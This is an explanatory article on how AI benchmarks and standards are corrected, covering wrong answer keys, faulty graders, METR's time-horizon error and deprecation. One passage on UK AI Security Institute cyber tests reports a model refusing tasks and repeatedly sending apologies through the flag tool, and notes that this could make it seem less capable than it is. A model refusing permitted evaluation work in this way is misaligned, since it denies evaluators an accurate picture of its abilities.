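# How AI Safety Standards, Benchmarks and Evaluation Catalogs Correct Their Errors

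## What can be wrong with a published test or standard, and how can it be put right?

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and for reporting the result so that others can compare it. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks (called items) with a scoring rule. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the share marked right. Companies quote these scores at product launches, and researchers use them to argue that a method works. Lawmakers also rely on benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists the provisions of the EU's AI Act that call for them, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

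Standards organisations publish the most formal guidance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issue International Standards, which set requirements. Under the joint rules of ISO/IEC (2026), their committees can also issue a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing, or a Technical Report, which must not contain requirements. Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, publish test results and help to write guidance. Staff of the UK institute, for example, worked on the checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which covers the testing of AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps). Independent evaluators include the non-profit METR, which estimates the length of the tasks that AI agents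 can finish. AI developers publish scores for their own models and sometimes release benchmarks, though university groups write many of the benchmarks that others run. Catalogs such as the OECD's list other people's tools and can spread the mistakes in them.

Little of this effort goes into correcting errors. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) divides a benchmark's life into five stages. It has 19 criteria for documentation and three for maintenance. It has none for retirement, because nobody can assess how a benchmark is retired while it is still in use.

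### What goes wrong

The mildest error is a misprint, where a number is published incorrectly although the work behind it is right. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a chart of deception rates in which the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4 (FlowingData, 2025). OpenAI then posted a revised chart that put GPT-5's rate of deception in coding tasks at 16.5%, which, according to PC Gamer, fits the height of the original bar.

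A wrong answer key does more damage because every model that answers correctly loses the point. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, reports that two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school statistics exam had wrong keys. One key listed the right three sampling methods in the wrong order.

Some grading errors are subtler. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required an agent to save a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters. The grading script searched the file for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction failed. Several rounds of human review had missed this. Graders can also be too lenient. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics chips, tried too narrow a range of inputs. Zhu and colleagues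 calculate that it therefore overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

The statistics can be wrong even when the test items and graders are sound. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the calculation, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

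Some tests contain no mistakes but still do not measure what they are meant to measure. They lack construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing of interest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and where they defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Eriksson and colleagues recount a medical case in which a model seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but was actually recognising the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. Eriksson and colleagues also cite evidence that several widely used safety benchmarks correlate highly with general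 capability. If so, a model can look safer just because it is more capable.

Contamination occurs when test items or their solutions appear in a model's training data, so the model may pass through memory rather than skill. In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Eriksson and colleagues report that the model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none added later. An agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test.

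A test can become obsolete in two ways. Something it depends on may change or disappear, as when a task requires a search engine that has since shut down. Models may also become too good at the test. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even its newly enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed so many of the tasks that their scores could hardly be used to distinguish between them.

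Finally, people can use a sound method for a purpose it does not fit. A time horizon is an estimate for the kinds of task in METR's collection. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that those tasks differ from real work in how much background knowledge they need, how well defined they are and how "messy" they are. If a firm concludes from an eight-hour horizon that a model can take over an employee's working day, including work that depends on knowing the firm's own code, the error is the firm's rather than METR's.

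A publisher can correct a misprint, a wrong answer key, a faulty grader or a miscalculation by editing what it published. Rewording an item does little to fix weak validity, contamination, obsolescence or misuse, because these depend on how the test relates to something outside it (an ability, a training set, the current web or a user's decision). This is one reason publishers need more than one remedy.

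### The remedies

| Remedy | What the publisher does | What becomes of earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Erratum (ISO and IEC: corrigendum) | Corrects a mistake and leaves the rest standing | Users check whether the mistake touched theirs |
| Amendment | Changes part of a standard's technical content | They keep their meaning under the older text |
| New version or edition | Replaces the whole document or test | They are not comparable with new ones unless someone reruns them |
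| Deprecation | Advises against using a benchmark, or part of it, for new evaluations | Unsettled, unless the notice deals with them |
| Withdrawal | Takes a standard or guideline out of force | They remain as a record of what applied at the time |
| Retraction | Declares that a finding or recommendation is unreliable | Nobody should rely on them |

An erratum corrects something that was wrong when the document was published, while an amendment updates something that has since become out of date. ISO/IEC allow a correction only for an error or ambiguity that was introduced inadvertently and could lead to incorrect or unsafe use of the document. Their rules forbid using corrections to update old information, which requires an amendment or a revision. An amendment revises part of the document, and the rest of the text is closed to comment. A document can have at most two amendments, and a third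 would require a new edition. Medical journals make much the same distinction. *Corrections and Version Control*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), reserves corrections for factual errors that someone should have recognised at the time of publication, and leaves later scientific developments to letters and new articles.

One document may need several remedies in turn. ISO/IEC 30141, a reference architecture for the Internet of Things, appeared in 2018, and the catalogue entry from IEC (2020) shows a corrigendum two years later and a second edition in 2024. Benchmark publishers tend to combine these steps in one release. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the estimated pace of AI progress rose. A reader cannot tell from the headline figure alone how much of the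 increase came from removing flawed tasks and how much from adding longer ones.

Deprecation is the remedy most specific to AI. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as avoiding a benchmark when evaluating current and future models. The paper gives seven grounds for deprecation: saturation, contamination, statistical bias, frequent annotation errors, an obsolete task, assumptions that no longer hold, and drift in the meaning of labels. Contamination or bias may require only partial deprecation, which removes or rebalances the affected items, while an obsolete task usually requires full deprecation. The paper sets no thresholds for these grounds and compares them to case law. It would also let an outside body deprecate a benchmark that its makers have abandoned.

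Deprecation and withdrawal guide what people do next, while retraction is meant to correct what they already believe. Journals also issue an interim notice, called an expression of concern, when there are credible doubts that an editor cannot yet settle. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends this notice when the inquiry will take some time, for instance several months.

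### Correction or retraction: a borderline case

A statistical mistake by METR distorted its estimates of a system's time horizon, the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of passing. METR models the chance of passing a task of length t as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The method was to pick the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, but until 3 March 2026 the calculation also subtracted a penalty that grew with β², which favoured flatter curves. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks in the set, a flatter curve crosses the 50% mark at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. For weak models it tended to be too short.

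ICMJE has a rule for pervasive errors of this sort, which it attributes to coding problems and miscalculations. If the direction and implications of the results don't change, the journal publishes a correction. If an honest error leads to a major change in the conclusions but the underlying science appears valid, the journal can retract the article and republish it in corrected form. Judged by size, METR's error seems to call for only a correction, because a 20% shift falls within confidence intervals that in many cases already extended a factor of two in either direction. But the error lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the speed of progress, which is what most readers consult the series to learn.

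Whether an error calls for an erratum or a retraction depends on how readers use the result. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards once a model's horizon reaches ten hours. An estimate of 12 hours triggers the promise, but a corrected estimate 20% lower, at 9.6 hours, does not. An erratum is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether horizons are growing, but the company needs to be told that the finding it acted on no longer stands, as a retraction would do. METR corrected the figures and kept the method, which was reasonable given how wide its intervals were, but this left readers who rely on a threshold to work out the consequences themselves.

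### Five steps from error to repair

Whatever the remedy, a complete correction has five steps, and it can stall at any of them. First, someone detects a possible error. Second, someone judges whether it is an error and how serious it is. Third, the publisher corrects the text, the test or the score. Fourth, the publisher notifies the people who relied on the old version. Fifth, those people, or the publisher on their behalf, repair what they built on the error.

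An odd pattern in the results is often the first sign of an error. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a pass rate of 0% over many trials as a sign of a broken task or grader before concluding that a model is incapable. *Beyond Accuracy* manually reviewed every question that no model or only one had answered correctly, and found its two wrong answer keys among them. The other questions with near-zero scores were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model could not see.

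To judge whether a task is at fault when an agent fails it, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) suggests asking whether a competent developer, reading only the prompt, could reliably produce a passing solution. If not, the task is at fault, even if the agent's work was also bad. Such judgments can be hard to make. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two AI models review 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks that test agents on websites and desktop software. Two groups of people then checked all the disagreements and a sample of the rest. The AI reviewers disagreed on 74 of the 150 failures, either about the verdict or about the type of failure. In the end, 122 failures were genuine. In 16 cases the grader had rejected a good result, in seven the task was broken, and five remained unclear.

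A corrected test item has to measure the same thing as the original. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Two expert teams independently proposed fixes, and a third group chose between them, favoring the smallest edit that preserved what the question was meant to test. The project passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and published the remaining 689 as uncertain because the available experts could not establish whether they were valid.

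Readers can easily miss a correction, because copies of the error remain after the original is fixed. OpenAI corrected the GPT-5 charts in its blog post, but Futurism's *Off the Charts* observed that the livestream still showed the old ones. San Joaquin and colleagues want a deprecation notice to appear in the same channels as the benchmark did, and want every catalog that lists the benchmark to mark it visibly. ICMJE asks for a prominent note on every superseded electronic version.

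The last step, repair, has the fewest rules. San Joaquin and colleagues' framework has three phases: assessment, reporting and notification. It deals with old results mainly by asking for an explanation in the report of how to read them. Their blueprint for the EU would also require developers who sell a model there to update its published documentation by a deadline.

### The arithmetic of a flawed test

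How far broken items distort a score depends on two quantities: how many there are, and what happens when a model meets one. An item is broken if its wording, key or grader is wrong, so that a pass or a fail says little about the model. Let b be the share of broken items, p the model's pass rate on the sound items and r its pass rate on the broken ones. The reported score is then

S = (1 − b)p + br.

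Suppose a test has 100 items with b = 0.2, so 80 are sound and 20 are broken, and a model passes 64 of the sound items, or 80%. If the broken items have wrong answer keys and the model never gives the wrong answer listed in the key, it passes none of them (r = 0) and scores 64%. If the broken items instead have graders that accept any answer, the model passes all 20 (r = 1) and scores 84%. The model's ability is the same in both cases, but the first score understates it and the second includes 20 points from items that didn't measure it.

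The distortion is S − p = b(r − p). Wrong keys therefore lower strong models' scores most, while lax graders raise weak models' scores most. A model with p = 0.3 would score 24% with wrong keys and 44% with lax graders. Rankings can also change. Suppose a rival passes only 70% of the sound items but 60% of the broken ones, perhaps because its training data contained the faulty key. It scores 56 + 12 = 68%, above the better model's 64%.

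Knowing b is not enough either. If a model scores 64% and a fifth of the items are broken, p could be anywhere from 55% (if the model passed every broken item) to 80% (if it passed none). Narrowing that range requires finding out which items are broken and scoring the rest separately.

Real tests show both effects. Where r is zero, no model can score above 1 − b. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites such a limit on ArabicMMLU, an exam-style benchmark, where wrong answer keys cap the best achievable score at about 96%. The paper's own audit removed 5.3% of the 69,168 items it examined across Arabic benchmarks. Rates ranged from 0.6% to 18.2%, the highest being for a medical benchmark, so the invented 20% is high but plausible. On Humanity's Last Exam, the eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average after the repair,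 and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong.

The airline section of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, is the clearest case of feigned ability. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the formula, the empty-response agent has p = 0, r = 1 and b = 0.38.

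Errors that make a model's score too low are easier to notice than errors that make it too high. A search that begins with the items every model fails will find wrong answer keys and over-strict graders but miss lax graders. *Jais 3* acknowledges that its audit does not detect defects in items that all the selected models answer correctly, and Dong and colleagues, who sampled only failures, could not estimate how many passes were undeserved. Corrections from such audits will therefore raise scores more often than they lower them.

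## How are errors in AI evaluations found?

### Experts answer the questions again

The most direct way to check an answer key is to have people who know the subject work through the questions. Such checks have found errors in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its makers collected the questions from free online sources with the help of students. Developers quoted MMLU scores for years before anyone checked the questions systematically.

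Outsiders were the first to notice errors in the MMLU benchmark. *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, a forum post, relayed findings from the video channel AI Explained that some questions had lost crucial context, apparently through copying errors, and others had ambiguous or wrong sets of answers. One commenter guessed that 1–2% of the answer labels were wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues re-annotated 5,700 questions by hand across all 57 subjects and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Some were simple mistakes, such as listing C as the answer when the source gave B. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

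Errors this concentrated barely change a model's overall score, but they make its virology score nearly meaningless. *Jais 3* cites the same re-check as evidence that accounting for the errors can change model rankings in the worst-affected subjects.

Reviewers who read the questions don't rely on model results, so they can catch a wrong answer key whether models pass or fail the item. But they won't see how a grader treats a correct answer in an unexpected format, and their time is expensive. When an exam board reuses questions, comparing the answer keys from different years is a much cheaper check. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) did this for Taiwanese exam questions and found that the official keys agreed in 99.91% of cases. The disagreements give only a lower bound on the error rate, since a key that was wrong in the same way every year would pass.

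### Models agree with each other and not with the key

Models now do well enough on MMLU that their disagreement with an answer key is evidence that the key is wrong. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used such disagreements to decide which keys to check. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key listed a different one. The researchers could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

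One of the questions is what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

The 2024 re-check had already corrected 34 of the 69 disputed keys. Yue and Vance found errors in 29 more, and six cases remained open, so a unanimous vote by the models against the key was right at least 91% of the time. But requiring unanimity missed 51 of the 85 keys that the earlier experts had corrected among the 5,406 questions, because a single model that slips or shares the key's mistake is enough to prevent it.

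A looser rule flags more questions but raises many false alarms. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged a question whenever at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key, which produced 1,140 flags. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked 998 of them and found the key wrong, and the models right, in only 238 (23.8%). In 653 cases the key was right and the majority of models had made the same mistake. A medical study, *From Small to Large* (2026), falls in between. It examined 94 questions that none of its 12 models had answered correctly and on which at least eight agreed on another answer. Two rounds of AI review upheld an objection to the key in 59 of them (63%). The three studies differ in subject, models and standard of proof, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a stricter vote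 does seem to produce more accurate flags while catching fewer errors.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) explains why a majority of models can agree on a wrong answer. A crowd's average is reliable only if its members' errors are mostly independent. Models train on overlapping data towards similar objectives, so when one gives a plausible wrong answer, others often give it too. Agreement among twelve models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent witnesses. When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, that is a good reason to check the key, but not enough to change it without an expert or a source.

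When the "right" answer is a preference, the number of errors found depends on who judges them. HH-RLHF is a set of paired chatbot replies, each with a label for the reply that a person preferred. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) automatically screened the dataset's test questions, then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the suspicious labels. Gemini confirmed 191 errors. The count fell to 118 when models from at least two of three companies had to agree, and to 38 when all three had to agree.

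### Statistical screening

Reviewers can also find suspicious items without reading them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the practice of reporting a benchmark result as one average score. Averaging makes sense only if the test measures a single ability, in which case the pattern of passes and fails must follow certain rules.

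Suppose the total score contains everything the test can reveal about a model's ability. Truong and colleagues show that, if a model's result on one item does not influence its result on another, the chance that it passes an item must then take the form

P(pass) = σ(θ − z),

where θ is the model's ability, z is the item's difficulty and σ is again the logistic function. Psychologists call this the Rasch model. The chance of a pass rises with ability on every item, so a model that does well overall should be more likely to pass any given item, and models that pass one item should tend to pass the others. No two items should be negatively correlated. If strong models fail an item that weak models pass, something may be wrong with it.

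The paper calculates three statistics for each item. The item-total correlation compares results on the item with total scores. The average tetrachoric correlation compares the item with each of the other items, assuming that each pass or fail reflects an underlying continuous quantity. The scalability coefficient adds up the item's covariances with all the other items and scales the sum by what chance would produce. A human expert then reviews items with low or negative values.

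One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, is meant to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype of a woman. In thick Australian slang, it asks for a character who is a South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, and a scheming tech entrepreneur. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about an actual bird and scored better as a result.

Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, using the results of between 40 and 91 models on each. Experts then inspected the 50 most suspicious items per benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. That rate applies only to the items flagged as most suspicious, not to the whole benchmark. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread the numeral seven as a three, which left the question without its correct option. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the grader accepted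 "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The expert also found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier manual revision had missed. Such errors can greatly affect rankings when models score near the top of the scale. After the earlier revision, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K, although only about 5% of the questions were invalid.

The method's weak point is its assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability. If a benchmark tests several skills, a valid item may require one that otherwise weaker models have, and the method will flag it, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. The statistics also can't detect errors in items that every model passes or every model fails, because a result that never varies can't correlate with anything. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is easy for an old multiple-choice test but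 nearly impossible for a new agent benchmark on which a single run takes days.

Each of the three statistics also missed some of the 88 GSM8K questions that the earlier revision had identified as invalid. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested different signals, based on the probabilities that models assign to each answer option, against the MMLU experts' labels. The two sets had 373 questions in common, and the experts had marked nine of these as flawed. The signals identified between two and four of the nine. This sample is tiny, but the result agrees with that from the larger GSM8K sample. Statistics are useful for deciding which questions an expert should read first, but they cannot show that the remaining questions are sound.

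### Scripts that mark agents' work

An agent's work is harder to mark than a multiple-choice answer, because two correct results can look different. In ELT-Bench, agents build data pipelines that extract data from several sources, load it into a warehouse and transform it into tables that fit a specification. A script then compares each column of each table with a reference. In the original evaluation, SWE-Agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, got about 1% of the tables right.

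In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the figure rose to 22.66%. They thought this was still low, since models do far better at the related task of turning a question into a database query. So they examined the 81 tasks in which the agent had produced tables but failed, which had 660 mismatched columns in total.

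For each column, another model (Claude Opus 4.5) tried to write a query that reproduced the reference values exactly. It succeeded for 630 columns, and each of these queries showed which reading of the specification the reference relied on, so a person could judge whether the agent's reading was wrong or merely different. For the other 30, it found no reasonable query that worked, which suggested that the reference was at fault. A data engineer read all the reports and assigned each mismatch a cause. Three other annotators classified a sample of 50 and agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.

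The agent was at fault in 442 mismatched columns and the benchmark in 218. In 156 of the 218, the script rejected a correct result. For example, the agent gave Aruba's economic growth rate as 0.0441, and the reference had the same number as a percentage, 4.41. Another 30 columns had bad reference data. One was supposed to mark posts by a website's "most influential user", but its values fitted only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked about 306th. Three engineers independently tried to write correct queries for the 30 columns, using the specification and the source data. On average, any two of them agreed only 57.8% of the time, so the team removed the columns. The remaining 32 mismatches came from ambiguous instructions, which the team left in place because handling ambiguity is part of the job.

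After these corrections, the same agent passed 66 of 203 tables (32.51%) instead of 46. The paper reports that 82.7% of the 81 failed tasks contained at least one benchmark error. But most of those tasks also contained agent errors, and only 12 failed purely because of the benchmark.

### When the grader is a model

Grading scripts handle free-form answers poorly, so many benchmarks use a judge, a model that decides whether an answer means the same as the reference answer. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems with its own judge, Omni-Judge. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for this kind of grading, for example because they asked for a proof or depended on a missing picture. The revised set is called Omni-MATH-2.

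The team then had five models answer the 4,181 untagged problems and graded every answer twice, once with Omni-Judge and once with the more capable GPT-5 mini. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of these disagreements and found that the benchmark itself was at fault in 14, usually because the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. The first reading had missed these errors because it covered only the problems, not the reference answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the other cases, mostly because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal, in one case two forms of the same fraction.

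The judges disagreed on about 8% of GPT-5's answers, which does not suggest that Omni-Judge is usually wrong. But 8% is a lot when the models being compared are only a few points apart, and replacing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place.

Comparing two judges can't expose a mistake that both make. Sixty-one of the tagged problems had originally come with a picture. For 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to answer, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, so a search for disagreements between them would have found only one of the 28.

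Automated graders of free-form answers can also accept far too many wrong ones. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), automated grading accepted 66.0% of the responses on MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, while human reviewers accepted 37.9%. The reviewers also checked 144 translated questions and found major defects in 38. In 23 of the 38, the answer options no longer matched those in the original, so correcting the English answer key would not have helped.

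### Reading transcripts

A score records only how a run ended. To find out what happened during the run, an evaluator has to look at the transcript, the log of everything the agent wrote and did. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests, in which nine models attempted each of 71 tasks ten times. Each task was to find and submit a hidden string, called a flag.

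Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noted anything odd. Some models refused outright, and others gave up after a first attempt and started giving the user instructions. Staff then measured how common these patterns were by checking transcript length, counting tool use, searching for keywords and using a second model to scan messages for particular statements.

The length check exposed the most serious fault. About 30% of one model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's own messages in them were variants of an apology for being unable to comply. It usually sent the apology through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate had counted these refusals as failures to solve the task, although the model had not tried to solve it. A safety test should not err in this direction, because someone who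 gets around the refusals may find the model more capable than its score suggests. The institute could not tell how much higher the score would have been without the refusals.

Transcript analysis is laborious. Many of these transcripts were longer than 10,000 words, and having a model scan just ten failed runs from each of the nine models for one statement cost about £30. Staff spot-checked the scanner's output but did not measure its accuracy, and the scanner had no access to the models' private reasoning or the output of their tools. Transcripts also cover only the run itself, so reading them could not have revealed METR's mistake, which was in the later calculation that turned results into time horizons.

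### The bias of auditing only failures

Many of these searches start with answers that the grader marked wrong, so they tend to miss incorrect answers that it accepted. Fixing only the errors they find can make a score less accurate than it was before the audit.

Take a test of 100 items on which a model scores 60. Suppose the grader has failed ten correct answers and passed ten wrong ones. Of the 60 passes, 50 are deserved, and ten of the 40 fails should have been passes, so the true score is also 60. The errors cancel. An auditor who rechecks only the fails finds ten mistakes, corrects them and reports a score of 70. Each correction is right, and the total is now ten points too high. (An auditor who rechecked only the passes would report 50.)

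More generally, let S be the reported score, f the number of undeserved fails and u the number of undeserved passes. The true score is

T = S + f − u,

while an audit of the fails produces S + f, which is too high by u. Before the audit, the score was off by the difference between f and u. It follows that auditing only the fails brings the score closer to the truth only if undeserved fails are more than twice as common as undeserved passes. On ELT-Bench, where the audit added 20 tables to the original 46, the new score is the better one provided that fewer than ten of those 46 were undeserved.

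The bias is weaker for wrong answer keys than for faulty graders. If one model passes an item by matching a wrong key, other models will probably answer correctly and be marked as failing. Auditors find the wrong key by reviewing those failures, and correcting it also removes the first model's undeserved point. A grader's mistake may affect only one answer, so correcting an unfair fail doesn't correct an unfair pass elsewhere.

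| Study | What prompts a closer look | Can it reveal undeserved passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues | Nothing; experts read the questions whatever the results | Yes, if the key is wrong |
| Yue and Vance | All 12 models fail the item | No |
| Truong and colleagues | Results on the item don't fit the rest of the test | Yes, unless every model passes |
| Zanoli and colleagues | The script rejects a column | Hardly; they checked 15 accepted columns |
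| Ballon and colleagues | Two judges disagree (after a reading of every problem) | Yes, unless both judges accept the answer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Oddities in failed runs, then automated checks on all runs | Some, such as lucky guesses |

None of these studies avoids the bias completely. Zanoli and colleagues came closest to testing for it on an agent benchmark. They mixed 15 columns that the script had accepted into a sample of 50, and three engineers who didn't know the script's verdicts upheld all 15. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if 18% of the accepted columns had been wrongly accepted, a sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20. The engineers also compared the agent's values with the reference values, so they would have missed cases where both were wrong.

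Reading every problem, not just the ones a model failed, can reveal suspicious correct answers. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem statement of a particular 2023 contest. Nobody could know this without the contest papers, yet GPT-5 answered correctly. Ballon and colleagues take that as a sign that the contest may have leaked into its training data.

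*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, illustrates the bias. Human reviewers re-marked a sample of the judging model's passes and fails without seeing its verdicts. In the 278 cases where the reviewers reached a clear answer, they upheld 186 of the model's 198 passes and 64 of its 80 fails. The model had therefore wrongly failed 16 answers and wrongly passed 12. Because these errors mostly cancelled out, its count of 198 passes was only four below the reviewers' count of 202. Correcting only the fails would have raised the count to 214, which is 12 too high. Passes and fails were sampled separately, so these figures need not match the error rates of the whole benchmark.

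*From Small to Large* used a similar safeguard for answer keys. It mixed 60 questions that all 12 models had answered correctly, according to the key, with 552 that had caused trouble, and hid from the AI auditor which were which. Its totals imply that at most six of the 60 had a questionable key. Removing every flagged question from either group raised each model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged apart from one tie. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), the tool UTBoost adds tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, to expose faulty repairs that the original tests accepted.

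The same selection can happen when people build a benchmark. ImageNet-Hard collects pictures that earlier image classifiers got wrong, and a good classifier will be marked wrong on a mislabelled picture. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two AI judges examined the pictures that came from collections other than ImageNet, and both judged the label wrong for 35.6% of them. Across the whole benchmark, between 42% and 48% of the recorded errors of the five most accurate models were on pictures with suspect labels, so some of the benchmark's difficulty comes from labelling mistakes.

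### Can outsiders report an error?

People who find an error also need a way to report it. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, from 0 for ignoring a criterion to 15 for meeting it fully. Three of the criteria cover maintenance. To meet them, a benchmark's developers must have checked within the past year that the code still works, maintain a feedback channel for users, and list a contact person. The average maintenance score was 9.7, just below the 10 that Reuel and colleagues consider reasonably good. Benchmarks for foundation models (large general-purpose models) averaged 9.1 and the others 10.8. MMLU had the lowest overall usability score of the 24, although the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had all reported results on it.

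These scores don't show whether benchmark makers correct errors, which matters more than whether they have a feedback channel. The average combines the feedback channel with two other criteria, and a benchmark can earn full marks for having a channel even if its makers never correct anything. Naming a contact person takes minutes, as Reuel and colleagues point out, so an average below 10 reflects low priority more than the effort required.

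More recent auditors have brought their findings to benchmark makers in different ways. Zanoli and colleagues proposed their corrections in ELT-Bench's public code repository. Their team included Tengjun Jin, the original benchmark's lead author, an advantage few auditors have. Truong and colleagues had one of AIR-Bench's authors inspect the flagged items. For the other benchmarks, Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports only that the researchers hoped to work with benchmark organisations to correct or remove flawed items. Ballon and colleagues published their revision as a separate dataset with a new name, so anyone who downloads the original Omni-MATH will still get the old problems unless its makers adopt the changes.

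## When is a benchmark repaired, and when is it withdrawn?

Once someone finds broken items in a benchmark, its makers can correct them, remove them or advise people to stop using the test, but often they do nothing. According to San Joaquin and colleagues, companies have an incentive to keep flawed tests because these often make the models they want to sell look better than they are. A new test also breaks the continuity of a leaderboard and can undermine claims that a company has already made. Benchmark makers may also resist changes in order to protect their earlier work and reputation, and no regulator requires them to reassess their benchmarks.

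In 2026, serious flaws came to light in three prominent benchmarks. OpenAI abandoned two of them, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which test whether AI agents can fix and extend software. Epoch AI, a research group, repaired the third, a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. FrontierMath had the largest known share of flawed items of the three, so a lower error rate can't explain why it was repaired rather than abandoned.

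### The proposed rules

San Joaquin and colleagues based their deprecation framework on Luccioni and colleagues' 2022 framework for datasets. The earlier framework already included a deprecation report and a central repository of deprecated datasets. A benchmark is easier to retire than training data because developers now use benchmarks mainly to test finished models, and they can run a replacement on the same models straight away.

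Some of the framework's grounds for deprecation, such as statistical bias, can be measured. If nearly all the samples in an anomaly detection test are harmless, a model can score well by calling everything harmless. Other grounds, such as outdated assumptions, depend more on judgement. In one popular test, a model has to find a single fact hidden in a long text. Many real applications require it to find several facts and reason about them, so a model that does well on the test may not do well in those applications.

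The paper sets no thresholds, so choosing between partial and full deprecation also requires judgement. A few correctable labelling errors may justify partial deprecation, and flaws in a "substantial" portion may justify dropping the affected subset or the whole benchmark, but the paper doesn't define "substantial". Two careful people could therefore apply the framework to the same audit and reach different decisions.

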